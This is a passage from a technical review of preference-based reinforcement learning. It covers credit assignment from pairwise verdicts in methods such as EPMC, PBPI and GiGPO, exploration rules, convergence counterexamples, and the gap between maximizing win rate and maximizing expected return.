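This mix can easily arise in practice, for example when an agent takes mid 89% of the time, bad 10% and good 1%, and the learner ignores pairs of runs with the same action. An agent that has hardly tried the best action then learns from its record to keep neglecting it. More data of the same kind will not help. *Rank Centrality* (2012) found that when the judge compares only a fixed subset of the pairs, ranking by wins has an error that stays above zero however many comparisons are made. For the same reason, *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022) uses win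 counts only when the data cover every pair.

One remedy is to also count pairs with matching actions, as half a win each. All three actions are then compared against the same mix of actions, and good's win rate is 63% and mid's is 54%. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) similarly credits each action with its wins minus its losses against the current policy's mix of actions.

Even then, a rarely tried action can lose ground to a worse one that the agent takes more often. In one of Yu's examples, the agent takes an action worth 1 about 68% of the time and takes two better actions, each worth 3, less than 6% of the time combined. The better actions never lose a comparison, but the update also depends on how often the agent takes an action, so the common action gains faster. Yu randomly searched 200,000 combinations of rewards and policies and found this kind of problem in 3.2% of them.

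### What a value for each pair can and can't fix

EPMC avoids the opponent problem by storing a separate value for each pair of actions. PBPI's ranker also avoids it, because it has a model for each pair. Under the probabilistic rule, if the runs share only one state, the entries tend toward 0.6 for good against mid and 0.9 for either against bad, no matter how often each pair is compared. Pairwise coupling then gives good a value of 0.56, mid 0.38 and bad 0.05, which ranks them correctly.

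But the entries for rare pairs are still noisy. Out of every 91 comparisons in the uneven mix, 81 are between mid and bad, 9 are between good and mid, and only 1 is between good and bad. The important comparison is between good and mid, and after nine verdicts there is a 27% chance that mid has won more of them. If the judge had divided the 91 comparisons equally among the three pairs, this chance would be about 13%.

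Entries for rare pairs also go out of date. With a learning rate of 0.1, an entry needs ten updates to lose about 65% of its old content. At one verdict per iteration, ten updates take about 11 comparisons for mid and bad, but about 910 for good and bad. An entry also depends on what the agent does afterward, so verdicts from an older, less skilled policy may stay in the table for a long time.

Exploration can distort the entries in the same way. Suppose a short route runs along a ledge and a longer one avoids it. An agent that sometimes takes random steps will fall off the ledge, so the judge will often prefer the longer route. That preference is right for the exploring agent but wrong for the final policy, which takes no random steps and would be safe on the ledge.

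### EPMC's exploration rule

EPMC has to try every action without wasting too many verdicts on bad ones. Wirth adapts EXP3, an algorithm for bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs. EXP3 is designed for the adversarial version, where the payoffs can change arbitrarily. He chose it because it needs few assumptions and never stops exploring, so the agent can't settle on a policy before it has learned enough about the judge's preferences.

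The probability of taking action *a* in state *s* is

π(a | s) = η/|A| + (1 − η) · exp(η G(s, a)/|A|) / Σ exp(η G(s, b)/|A|)

The sum runs over all actions *b*, and |A| is the number of actions. G(s, a) is a running total that grows in each iteration by the action's current estimated value divided by the probability of taking that action.

The first term gives every action a probability of at least η/|A|, however low its total. The second term divides the remaining probability among the actions, giving more to those with higher totals. The parameter η, which lies between 0 and 1, controls both this minimum and how sharply the agent responds to differences between totals. The table shows the probability of choosing one of three actions when its total exceeds each of the other two by a given amount.

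| η | No lead | Lead of 10 | Lead of 50 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 40% | 69% | 93% |
| 0.35 | 33% | 52% | 76% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 51% | 60% | 60% |

Raising η makes the agent react faster but leaves more permanent exploration, from almost none at low η to a lot at high η.

The floor guarantees that every pair of actions continues to be compared in states the agent keeps visiting, though not equally often. With η = 0.35, the favored action eventually has a probability of 77% and the other two about 12% each. When two runs pass through the same state, they take the same action 62% of the time, which yields no action preference. They compare the favored action with each of the others 18% of the time, and the other two with each other only 3% of the time. This is a sensible use of verdicts if the favored action is the best one, but if it isn't, the agent will be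 slow to learn which of the others should replace it.

#### An ambiguity in the running total

Standard EXP3 adds only to the total for the action the gambler took. It divides by that action's probability to compensate for rare actions getting fewer chances. Wirth's formula doesn't restrict the update to the action taken, and without that restriction the two credit rules lead to quite different exploration.

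Under the probabilistic rule, all values are positive, so dividing by an action's probability favors rare actions. An action with a value of 0.2 and a probability of 12% gains about 1.7 per iteration, while one with a value of 0.55 and a probability of 77% gains only 0.7. The rare action's probability rises until the probabilities are roughly proportional to the values. The parameter η hardly affects the result. If left, straight and right have values of 0.545, 0.214 and 0.222, as in the earlier example, the agent ends up going left 56% of the time with η = 0.35 and 53% with η = 0.7.

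Under the numeric rule with positive rewards, the worst action has a negative score. Dividing by a small probability then makes its total fall faster, so it drops to the floor, and η sets the height of the floor. (For costs, the scores need the opposite sign here too.)

### How much η mattered

Wirth varied η on his three control tasks, with two runs and therefore one verdict per iteration.

| Task | Numeric rule | Probabilistic rule |
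|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | Best near 0.35, but nearly all values converged | Upper quartile converged near 0.7; median and lower quartile did not converge |
| Mountain car | Best near 0.35, with a strong effect | Almost no effect |
| Acrobot | Best near 0.6 | Hardly converged |

For the numeric rule, extreme values of η did badly in all three tasks. In cart pole, they mainly hurt the lower quartile of trials, so a good η seems mainly to have prevented failures. Wirth concludes that balancing exploration and exploitation well is important, but that his version of EXP3 probably does not suit every task and algorithm.

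If Wirth's program followed the formula as written, the missing restriction may explain why η had so little effect on the probabilistic rule in mountain car. The results for the other two tasks provide little evidence about this, because the rule needed batches of 15 and 45 verdicts there, and he varied η only with batches of one verdict.

It is also hard to say why acrobot needed a higher η. With 10,000 cells, the agent may benefit from more random actions, or it may need to react faster because it visits each cell so rarely. η controls both, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

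### Convergence with numeric rewards

In Wirth's experiments, both versions of EPMC reached good policies when they had enough verdicts per iteration, but he doesn't prove that they always will. The lack of a proof is not very surprising, because the same question remained open for decades for a much simpler method with numeric rewards.

Monte Carlo Exploring Starts begins each run with a randomly chosen state and action, after which the agent follows its current best policy. The agent averages the returns for each action and switches to whichever action has the highest average. Since every state and action keeps coming up as a start, it seems that the averages should eventually lead to the best policy.

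*On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (Wang and Ross, 2020) proves convergence for tasks where an optimal policy never returns to a state within a run. These tasks include all deterministic environments and some random ones, such as blackjack. *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts* (2020) gives further results for both uniform and nonuniform starts.

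But random starts are not enough in general. *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) gives a counterexample with three states in a ring. In each state, "move" gives a reward of 1 and "stay" gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and each run has a 10% chance of ending after every action. Always moving is optimal, with a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26. From the starting values chosen in the paper, 99.6% of simulations converged to a point where both actions had an estimated value of about 1.615 in every state.

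The failure occurs because a new result shifts an average less when the average already includes more results. A deliberately awkward schedule uses the current estimates to choose 90% of the starts, and the rest are uniformly random. Under this schedule, the agent updates "move" more often than "stay". If "move" has 200 results and "stay" has 100, a new result shifts the average for "stay" about twice as far. Whenever the agent reaches the optimal policy, both estimates are too low and start to rise. The estimate for "stay" rises faster and overtakes the estimate for "move", so the agent abandons the optimal policy again.

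This version credits only the first action of each run. For the version that also credits later actions, Oliviers and Vinnicombe built a ring of 13 states and ran 40,000 simulations of a billion steps each. The share of simulations that escaped the bad solution fell from about 19% to 0.01% as the number of earlier updates to each "stay" action rose from 3,000 to 12,000. This is strong evidence of failure, though not a proof.

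Oliviers and Vinnicombe also found a fix for the version that credits only first actions, which is to divide the learning rate by the probability of starting with that action in that state. If the agent starts with one action 90% of the time and another 10%, a base rate of 0.01 becomes about 0.011 for the first and 0.1 for the second. On average, both estimates then move at the same speed. They proved that this leads to the best policy if every starting state-action pair keeps some minimum probability and the base rate shrinks suitably over time. The fix requires only the agent's own action probabilities, not how often each state occurs, so it is practical for a problem like chess, which has around 10⁴⁵ positions but only tens of legal moves in each.

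### What carries over to preferences

A learner that compares pairs of first actions would probably not get stuck on the three-state counterexample. The agent there got stuck because it estimated "move" and "stay" separately, so one estimate could catch up with the other, whereas a verdict compares the two actions directly. In this task, a run that begins with "move" is more likely to win than one that begins with "stay", whatever the agent does afterward, so the verdicts consistently change the entry in the right direction.

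With three or more actions, the speed of updates matters again, because some pairs meet far more often than others. By analogy with the fix, EPMC could divide its learning rate by the probability that the two actions meet. With the probabilities above, the rarest pair would then learn about seven times as fast per verdict as a pair that includes the favorite. But the proof would not cover this version, for several reasons:

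- It requires samples whose average is the true Q-value, whereas a verdict only records which run won.
- It applies only to crediting the first action, and EPMC's estimates for later states rest on further assumptions.
- It requires a learning rate that shrinks toward zero, while EPMC's is fixed. With a rate of 0.1, the entry for an action that wins 60% of its comparisons would keep fluctuating, and would be below 0.5 roughly a fifth of the time, even if the runs shared only one state.

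### Preference methods with guarantees

Several other methods do have guarantees, but they all make stronger assumptions about exploration than EPMC does. The simplest assumption is that the agent already knows how the environment works, so it only has to explore the judge's preferences. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) makes this assumption and also assumes a particular mathematical form for those preferences. It bounds the total regret, which is how much worse the agent does than the best policy while it learns. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

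Xu and colleagues don't assume a known environment. Like PBPI, their first method, PPS, uses a simulator that can start a run in any state. It works backward from the last step of the task, comparing actions in each state until it finds a good one. The agent's later actions are already fixed when two actions are compared, so the preferences remain valid. With a suitable procedure for comparing actions, the number of preferences needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the square of the run length. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many preferences.

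PEPS, their second method, works without a simulator. It gives the agent an artificial reward of 1 for reaching a chosen state, so that ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to reach it. EPMC's random exploration is a poor substitute. If the agent must take ten particular actions in a row to reach a state, and each has the minimum probability of 12%, it will succeed about once in two billion attempts.

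Both of their guarantees also require that if one policy is worth more than another from some state, its runs win the judge's comparisons more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value.

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, also work backward and steer the agent to visit the states at each step as evenly as possible. Their method, BSAD, counts wins for each pair of actions but compares some pairs more often than others. It picks an action that could still be the best and compares it with the action that has the best plausible chance of beating it. The margin of error is wider for pairs that have rarely been compared, so that a result based on little data isn't mistaken for a clear one. The method moves on only when, in every state at that step, one action beats all the others by more than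 the margin of error.

BSAD finds the best policy with any probability the user chooses, if the agent can reach every state and one fixed policy is best everywhere. But judging is harder than in EPMC, because the judge has to compare two batches of runs rather than two single runs and say, without mistakes, which batch is better on average.

PPS, PEPS and BSAD use each preference to learn about only one state, the one where the two actions were deliberately different. This makes them more like PBPI than EPMC, and their guarantees do not cover the extra credit EPMC assigns in later states.

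## Why runs must share a start state, and what happens when later states do not repeat

PBPI and EPMC compare only runs that began in the same state. Without this restriction, a preference for one run over another could reflect where the runs started instead of what the agent did.

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal and every step gives a reward of -1. All routes pass through a junction, J. From there, the west exit leads to the goal in 2 steps and the east exit in 5.

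| Run | Steps to J | Exit | Steps from J to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | West | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | East | 5 | 6 |

The judge prefers run 2 because it was shorter, but it was shorter only because it started nearer the goal. The agent took the wrong exit in run 2, and if both runs had started from the same state, run 1 would have been three steps shorter.

If the runs approach J from different directions, J is their only overlap state. EPMC's probabilistic rule then gives the east exit an estimate of 1, the largest possible error. The numeric rule does less harm because the learner drops its estimate of (5/6)/(2/12) = 5. With graded feedback, the numeric rule would give the correct estimate of 2.5 (5 steps against 2), but Wirth's filter would drop it too because it contradicts the verdict.

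More verdicts can solve the problem if the starts are random. If each run begins 1 or 10 steps from J with equal probability, a run through the west exit loses only when it has the long approach and the run through the east exit has the short one, so the west exit wins 75% of the time. This works because an agent with a fixed policy chooses its exit the same way wherever it came from. But if an engineer tests an old policy in small rooms and a new one in large rooms, more verdicts of the same kind won't show which policy is better.

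### Can any method compare runs with different starts?

Wirth and colleagues wrote in their 2017 survey that they knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between runs with different initial states. Wirth repeated this in his thesis.

This claim seems right for methods that turn a verdict directly into a preference between actions, but too strong for methods that fit a reward to each step, including those that compare short segments from anywhere in a run. In the example, a reward of −1 per step fully explains why run 2 won, so a method that fits step rewards need not credit the east exit. The survey's own outline of this approach pools runs from several start states before choosing a pair to compare, and doesn't require the pair to share a start.

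The confound can still return if a segment ends before the goal. A judge may prefer the segment that began closer to the goal because it looks more promising, and the learner may then credit that segment's actions for an advantage that came from its starting position.

### What a shared start requires

EPMC must start every run in a batch from the same state. This is easier than starting runs from any state the learner needs to know about, as PBPI must, but it still usually requires a simulator that can be reset. Yu lists this requirement among the limitations of his own method. Someone has to carry a physical robot back to its starting position, and even then its battery will be lower and the furniture may have moved.

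Sharing a start state is much easier with language models. The prompt is the start state, and each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes is an action. Two answers to the same prompt therefore have exactly the same start state, and producing a second answer only requires running the model again. If the judge compared answers to different prompts, an answer might win because its prompt was easier.

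When an agent uses tools, each run must start with the same environment state as well as the same prompt. If the agent buys the last blue shirt from an online shop in one run, the shop has to be reset before the next. Otherwise, the next run starts in a different situation even though the instructions are identical.

### Where runs meet again

A shared start guarantees only one overlap state. To learn about later states, EPMC needs the runs to meet again.

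In a small tabular problem, runs that share a start state often share later states too. Suppose an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid from corner to corner, moving only right or down. If it chooses its moves at random, two runs share on average about two of the five squares between the start and the goal.

In a continuous environment, states almost never repeat exactly. A pole leaning at 2.31° and one leaning at 2.32° are different states, and a table can't transfer anything from one to the other. Wirth therefore lists discrete states as a requirement of EPMC. He divided each dimension into ten intervals, which becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would have 10¹⁴ cells.

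Wider intervals produce more repeats, but they also combine states that need different actions. In the mountain car task, one car may have just enough speed to reach the top and should keep going, while another in the same cell is too slow and should roll back to gain speed.

In text, if the state is the whole conversation so far, two conversations that differ once can never share a state again. EPMC could then derive only one action preference from each verdict, at the turn where the conversations diverge. The probabilistic rule would also give that preference too little weight, because it counts the identical earlier turns as overlap states.

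*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) reports the same limitation in an experiment that matched dialogues by their exact history. Once two dialogues diverged, the learner could no longer compare their individual steps and had only the result of the whole dialogue.

### GiGPO: comparing actions at repeated states

Language agents often work in environments where the current situation, such as a web page or a room, can be recorded separately from the history. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that uses this separate record to assign credit to individual steps. GiGPO looks for "anchor states", which occur more than once in a group of runs. These are much like EPMC's overlap states, but GiGPO uses numeric rewards instead of preferences.

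The agent makes eight runs of the same task from the same initial state. Each step then gets credit from two sources:

credit = (return of the run − average return in the group) + (reward-to-go from this step − average reward-to-go from this state)

One version also divides each part by its standard deviation. The part for the whole run comes from GRPO, a standard training method that gives every step of a run the same credit. If no state repeats, the other part is zero, so only GRPO's credit remains.

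Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a shopping task. In one run, the agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and succeeds. In another, it clicks "next page" and fails. Suppose success earns 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the purchase comes one step after the right click:

| Action on the results page | Reward-to-go | Difference from the average |
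|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Wrong item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is correct, and two of the three entries come from a single run. This is every-visit estimation in the textbook sense. EPMC can't do this with these two clicks because each verdict compares two runs.

The wrong click gets positive credit because the agent later recovered. When the only reward comes at the end, GiGPO has much the same problem as EPMC, since a successful result counts in favor of every earlier step. Discounting gives the two clicks different credit only because one came later.

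GiGPO still outperformed GRPO. Feng and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online store. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 72.8% to 86.1% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.4% in WebShop. The extra calculations added only about half a second to training iterations of about six minutes.

GiGPO did less well in Yu's experiments with simulated robots, where states repeated only at the shared start, so it could assign credit only to whole runs. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, GiGPO reached a return of 334, while Yu's basic method, which compares runs at each time step and uses no rewards, reached 1,481. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, GiGPO reached 1,719 and Yu's method 1,881, a difference well within the uncertainty. A lack of repeated states therefore does not always hurt, but it can leave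 a method that uses numeric rewards far behind one that does not.

### How often language agents revisit a state

Estimates of how often states repeat vary widely, partly because researchers define a match differently. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts matches by current state, and then by current state plus recent history. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) gives figures for exact matches in ALFWorld. *KnowGPO* (2026) studies agents that search for information, and counts two steps as matching if their retrieved texts or search queries are similar enough.

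| Task | What has to match | Steps with a match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Current state | 97% | He and colleagues |
| ALFWorld | Current state and four earlier states | 19% | He and colleagues |
| WebShop | Current state | 90–92% | He and colleagues |
| WebShop | Current state and four earlier states | 9% | He and colleagues |
| ALFWorld | Exact state | 64–70% | *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* |
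| Search | Similar retrieved text | 51.8% | *KnowGPO* |
| Search | Similar queries | 79.4% | *KnowGPO* |

The two figures for matching only the current state in ALFWorld, 97% and 64–70%, are hard to reconcile. The disagreement may come from confusing groups with steps. Feng and colleagues report that less than 35% of the *groups* in ALFWorld contained a single step. If 35 of 100 groups have one step and the other 65 have eight each, only about 6% of the *steps* lack a match. But *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* describes its unmatched 30–36% as a share of steps, so the disagreement may have another cause.

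Repeated states are also not always useful. Early in training, many of the repeats in Feng and colleagues' runs came from invalid actions and loops. Later, most groups had six to eight members because all eight runs had begun to behave alike, and if every run takes the same action in a state, there are no different actions to compare.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore uses a repeated state only if the agent tried at least two different actions there and the returns varied. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when histories also had to match, 33.7% of steps in WebShop and 44.5% in ALFWorld got no credit from comparisons, either because they had no match or because all the returns were the same.

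### Similar states instead of identical ones

Wirth points out that comparing different states would require a measure of distance or similarity, and several recent methods for language agents use one. When the environment supplies a fixed description of each state, *Back to the Definition* (2026) looks for exact matches. For free text, it converts each state into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and merges states whose embeddings are close enough, because a language model may word the same content slightly differently.

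*BiPACE* (2026) groups states by the language model's internal activity, treating two states as comparable if the model responds to them in the same way. This produces many more usable groups but adds some bias, which the paper bounds in terms of how different the grouped states can be.

Merging states with similar descriptions is risky because they can require different actions. "You are at the sink holding a dirty mug" and "You are at the sink holding a clean mug" differ by one word, but the agent should wash only the dirty one. If EPMC merged these states, the original confound would return mid-run. The run with the clean mug could win because it was already further along, and its action at the sink would get the credit.

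*Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) tested how often this kind of error occurs. The researchers selected 300 states, 100 for each of three best actions, and checked whether states with similar embeddings had the same best action. When a language model first enriched the state descriptions, the nearest state had the same best action more than 95% of the time. A small network trained briefly on the task did only modestly better than an untrained one. So a similarity measure can work well, but it depends heavily on how the states are represented.

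KnowGPO compares what the agent has learned so far instead of the latest text, and it matches two steps only if this accumulated knowledge is exactly the same. This sorted the steps into 4,872 groups, whereas matching by similar retrieved text produced 32,267, so many more steps matched at least one other. Comparing knowledge suits search because the order in which an agent finds two facts often doesn't matter.

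### When the judge knows more than the state records

Even an exact match between states can mislead the learner if the recorded state is incomplete. Assigning credit to individual states makes sense only if each state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next (the Markov property). When the credit comes from preferences, each state must also contain everything from the past that affects how the judge will value what happens next.

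Suppose a robot guides tourists for a day. The tourists choose a museum or a park for the morning, and the robot chooses between them for the afternoon. The judge prefers days with variety, but the robot's state at lunchtime records only the time and place. If 70% of groups choose the museum in the morning, an afternoon at the park will add variety 70% of the time, and an afternoon at the museum 30%. When the judge compares two days with different afternoons, the park wins 49% of the time, the museum wins 9%, and the rest are ties.

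The learner will conclude that the park is better. But if 70% of groups chose the park in the morning, it would conclude the opposite. Neither action is better in the state as recorded, because the right choice depends on what the group did in the morning.

Wirth and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's true criterion may not have the Markov property. They argue that the learner need not reconstruct that criterion, as long as it finds a reward function that leads to the same best policy. No reward that depends only on the recorded state can do this here, because the best policy depends on what happened in the morning.

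Recording the morning's choice is one solution, but every added detail makes exact matches rarer. In language agents that remember their recent history, He and colleagues found that comparing steps with the same current state but different histories gave noticeably biased credit. However, training failed when it used only steps whose whole remembered history matched. Such steps were rare and came in small groups, which made the estimates noisy.

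HGPO compares each step with several groups of steps, from those that share only its current state to those that also share up to four earlier states. It gives closer matches more weight. With the smaller of two models, its success rate was 78.1% in WebShop and 94.9% in ALFWorld, compared with 73.2% and 93.3% for GiGPO. With the larger model, the gains were 1.5 percentage points in WebShop and 0.3 in ALFWorld.

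An agent can also write its own summary of the state. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a booking agent records details such as what the user wants and what information is missing. Steps with the same summary form a group. The grouping works even if a summary is wrong, as long as the agent makes the same mistake whenever it is in the same situation.

But this doesn't help with information that only the judge has. A judge may notice that a user has become impatient and would be annoyed by another question, while the agent's summary records only that the date is missing. Showing the judge only what the state records would remove the mismatch, but the judge could then not object to things the designer forgot to include, which is one of the main reasons to ask a judge.

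## Winning more often versus earning more on average

Averaging verdicts estimates how often an action wins, not its Q-value, even if the runs share a start state, the recorded state is complete and the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in one run and *a′* in another, with returns R and R′. Averaging R − R′ over many such pairs estimates how much more *a* earns in expectation, but a verdict records only the sign of that difference. When outcomes are random, the action that wins more often can therefore earn less on average.

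In Yu's example, action 1 always yields 0, while action 2 yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. Action 2 therefore wins 90% of comparisons, but its mean return is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so action 1 earns more on average.

The size of the loss has no effect on the verdicts. Action 2 would win 90% of the time whether the bad outcome were −9, which would give the two actions the same mean, or −1,000,000. More verdicts would only make the learner's estimate of that 90% more precise.

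### What PBPI and EPMC would choose

PBPI compares average returns in the pole and car tasks and counts wins in the cancer simulation. With enough runs, comparing average returns would lead it to choose action 1. If it instead counts wins over ten pairs of runs, action 2 has a 74% chance of winning at least nine, which is enough to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level. PBPI would then learn to choose action 2.

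The difference could matter a lot in medicine. A dose that leaves nine patients in ten with a slightly smaller tumor than the usual dose does, at the same toxicity, but kills the tenth would win 90% of comparisons. Fürnkranz and colleagues objected that a reward of −60 for a death is arbitrary, but counting wins also gives a death a fixed weight, equal to that of one slightly smaller tumor.

Their formal framework is more cautious than their algorithm. It uses stochastic dominance, which ranks one policy above another only if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to achieve that outcome or a better one. Action 2 is more likely to achieve 1, and action 1 is more likely to achieve at least 0, so neither dominates and the framework leaves them unranked.

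EPMC's probabilistic rule chooses action 2. Its entries are win rates shrunk toward 1/2, so the entry for action 2 would average 0.9 if the runs shared one state and 0.63 if they shared three.

The numeric rule can do better only if the run lengths contain the information missing from the verdicts. The rule needs all returns to have the same sign, so we add 21 to Yu's numbers. After action 1, a robot stays upright for 21 steps. After action 2, it stays upright for 22 steps with probability 0.9 and for 1 step otherwise. If the robot makes this choice at the start of the run, binary verdicts leave both entries at zero. If it makes the choice ten steps in, a win for action 2 produces an estimate of (22/32)/(21/31) − 1 = 0.015, and a loss produces (1/11)/(21/31) − 1 = −0.87. The average is −0.07, while the reverse entry, for action 1, averages 0.63, so the rule correctly chooses action 1. It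 could not do so if the bad outcome were, for example, a broken vase in a run of normal length.

### Three actions that beat one another in a circle

With three or more actions, there may be none that beats all the others. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with three loaded dice in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*. We can treat each die as an action and the number it shows as the return.

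| Action | Possible returns | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (probability 5/6) or 1 (1/6) | 3.5 |
| B | 3 (5/6) or 6 (1/6) | 3.5 |
| C | 5 (1/2) or 2 (1/2) | 3.5 |

A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 58% of the time, and C beats A 58% of the time. The judge always prefers the higher number, so the cycle comes from chance alone. Changing B's 6 to 60 would raise its mean to 12.5 without changing any verdict.

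The methods handle the cycle differently:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBPI, votes of 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PBPI, votes between 0 and 1 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise coupling, one shared state | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Simple vote counting gives a three-way tie. The other two methods choose A because of its large lead over B, even though C usually beats A. *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2018), which applies preferences to planning, searches for an action that beats every other action, but none exists here.

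If winning is the goal, the best policy chooses randomly among A, B and C, with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. None of the three actions wins against this mixture more often than it loses. PBPI and EPMC cannot learn the mixture because their final policies pick a single action in each state.

### Is the goal a high return or a win?

One position is that the judge has a hidden return in mind and the agent should maximize its expected value. Wirth writes of the expert's internal utility and measures success by the returns his agents achieve. On this view, choosing action 2 in the example is a mistake, and the win rate is a flawed stand-in for expected return. His probabilistic rule therefore estimates the win rate, although it is meant to maximize expected return.

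The other position is that the goal is to win more often. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, define one policy as better than another if its runs win against the other's more often than they lose. Their method tries variations of its best policies and keeps those that beat the most rivals, which gives a ranking even when the preferences between policies form a cycle. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, there is a randomized policy that wins at least as often as it loses against every other policy.

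Gilbert and colleagues describe both positions with one formula, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. A function φ(f, f′) measures how strongly the judge prefers final state *f* to *f′*, with φ(f′, f) = −φ(f, f′). To compare two policies, they average φ over all pairs of final states, weighting each pair by the probability that the first policy ends in *f* and the second in *f′*.

- If φ is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the average is the win rate minus the loss rate. Action 2 scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 against action 1.
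- If φ is the difference between two returns, the average is the difference in expected return. Action 2 scores −1.1.

The disagreement is therefore about which φ describes what the judge wants. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who wants to finish first but may go off the track and be out of the race. They trained one policy to win as often as possible and three to maximize expected reward, each with a different penalty for going off the track. Each unit of time taken to finish reduced the reward by 1.

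| Policy | Off the track | Average finishing time | Win-maximizer's wins and losses against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-maximizing | 41% | 5.29 | – |
| Penalty of 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% and 36% |
| Penalty of 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% and 34% |
| Penalty of 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% and 34% |

With a penalty of 25, the win-maximizing policy wins more races but earns less on average, about −13.4 per race compared with about −12.7 for the policy trained on that penalty. That is sensible for a racing driver, but a taxi driver who left the road on 41% of trips would be dangerous.

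Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a more general argument for win rates in *Preference learning made easy*. They prove that a win rate is the only measure of a model that depends solely on preferences and how often the model produces each output. (They include win rates computed after stretching or compressing the probability of each preference.) This is a good reason to report win rates when verdicts are all we have, since any other goal needs information or assumptions that the verdicts don't supply. But the proof doesn't show that people want to win as often as possible, and in the medical example most people would want to supply the extra information or assumptions.

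### A value that depends on the opponent

If winning is the goal, each step still needs a value. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, define one for conversations in which the judge compares only complete dialogues. Leaving out a penalty for straying from a reference policy, it is

Q(s, a; π, π′) = E[ P(x ≻ π′) ]

Here *x* is the finished conversation that results when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy π. P(x ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers *x* to one produced by another policy, π′. The value of a step is therefore the chance that the whole conversation wins.

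This value depends on π′ because a conversation can only win when compared with another conversation. With the dice, choosing C has a value of 0.58 if the opponent always plays A, but 0.42 if the opponent always plays B. The best choice also depends on the opponent. C is best against A, A against B, and B against C. An ordinary Q-value would be 3.5 in every case.

The opponent begins at the start of the conversation, not in state *s*. Shani and colleagues explain that a good policy should also beat policies that never reach *s*. Suppose a tutor has confused a student so badly that even the best continuation wins only 10% of the time against a typical lesson. If the opponent also had to start with a confused student, two equally good tutors would each win half the time, and the value would not reflect the earlier mistake.

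Once the opponent is fixed, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end, equal to the probability of beating that opponent. In Yu's example, with an opponent who always takes action 1, the outcomes 1, 0 and −20 would earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Monte Carlo averages would then estimate the right quantity, but they would go out of date whenever the opponent changed.

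Shani and colleagues have the agent play against itself, so the opponent improves along with it. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already set this goal for single replies. Shani and colleagues prove their method reaches a version of the equilibrium that includes the penalty, if the agent can store a value for every state. They tested a neural-network version on simulated car sales, where the true reward was the sale price. It did about as well as a method that learned from the prices directly, so aiming to win more often doesn't always lead to noticeably different behavior from aiming to earn more on average.

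### When the two goals agree

In the simplest case, the environment is deterministic and the agent follows a fixed, nonrandom policy after the action. Each action then has only one possible return, so the action with the higher return always wins.

Even in deterministic problems, win rate and average return can rank actions differently when the policy is random. Yu generated 300 such problems in which the agent chose its actions at random. Yu's update, which compares each run with others at the same time step, ranked 107 of 5,011 pairs of actions (2.1%) opposite to their Q-values. But the win rate is not necessarily the worse guide, because these Q-values also reflect accidents that happen only while the agent explores, like the falls from the ledge in the earlier example.

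The goals can also agree when outcomes are random:

- If every run either succeeds (a return of 1) or fails (0), an action's win rate minus its loss rate equals the difference in expected return. An action that succeeds 80% of the time wins 32% of its comparisons with one that succeeds 60% of the time and loses 12%, and the difference is 20 percentage points.
- If the difference between two returns varies symmetrically around its mean, the action with the higher mean doesn't lose more often than it wins. This holds for independent, normally distributed returns.
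- If one action stochastically dominates another, it is at least as good by both measures.

Zhang and Ranganath identify another case, in which each answer has a hidden score and the judge's chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The same policy then maximizes every version of the win rate and the average score, because a language model can always give the answer with the highest score. An agent in a random environment can choose its actions but not their outcomes, so this result does not rule out the conflict in Yu's example.

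### What graded verdicts would repair

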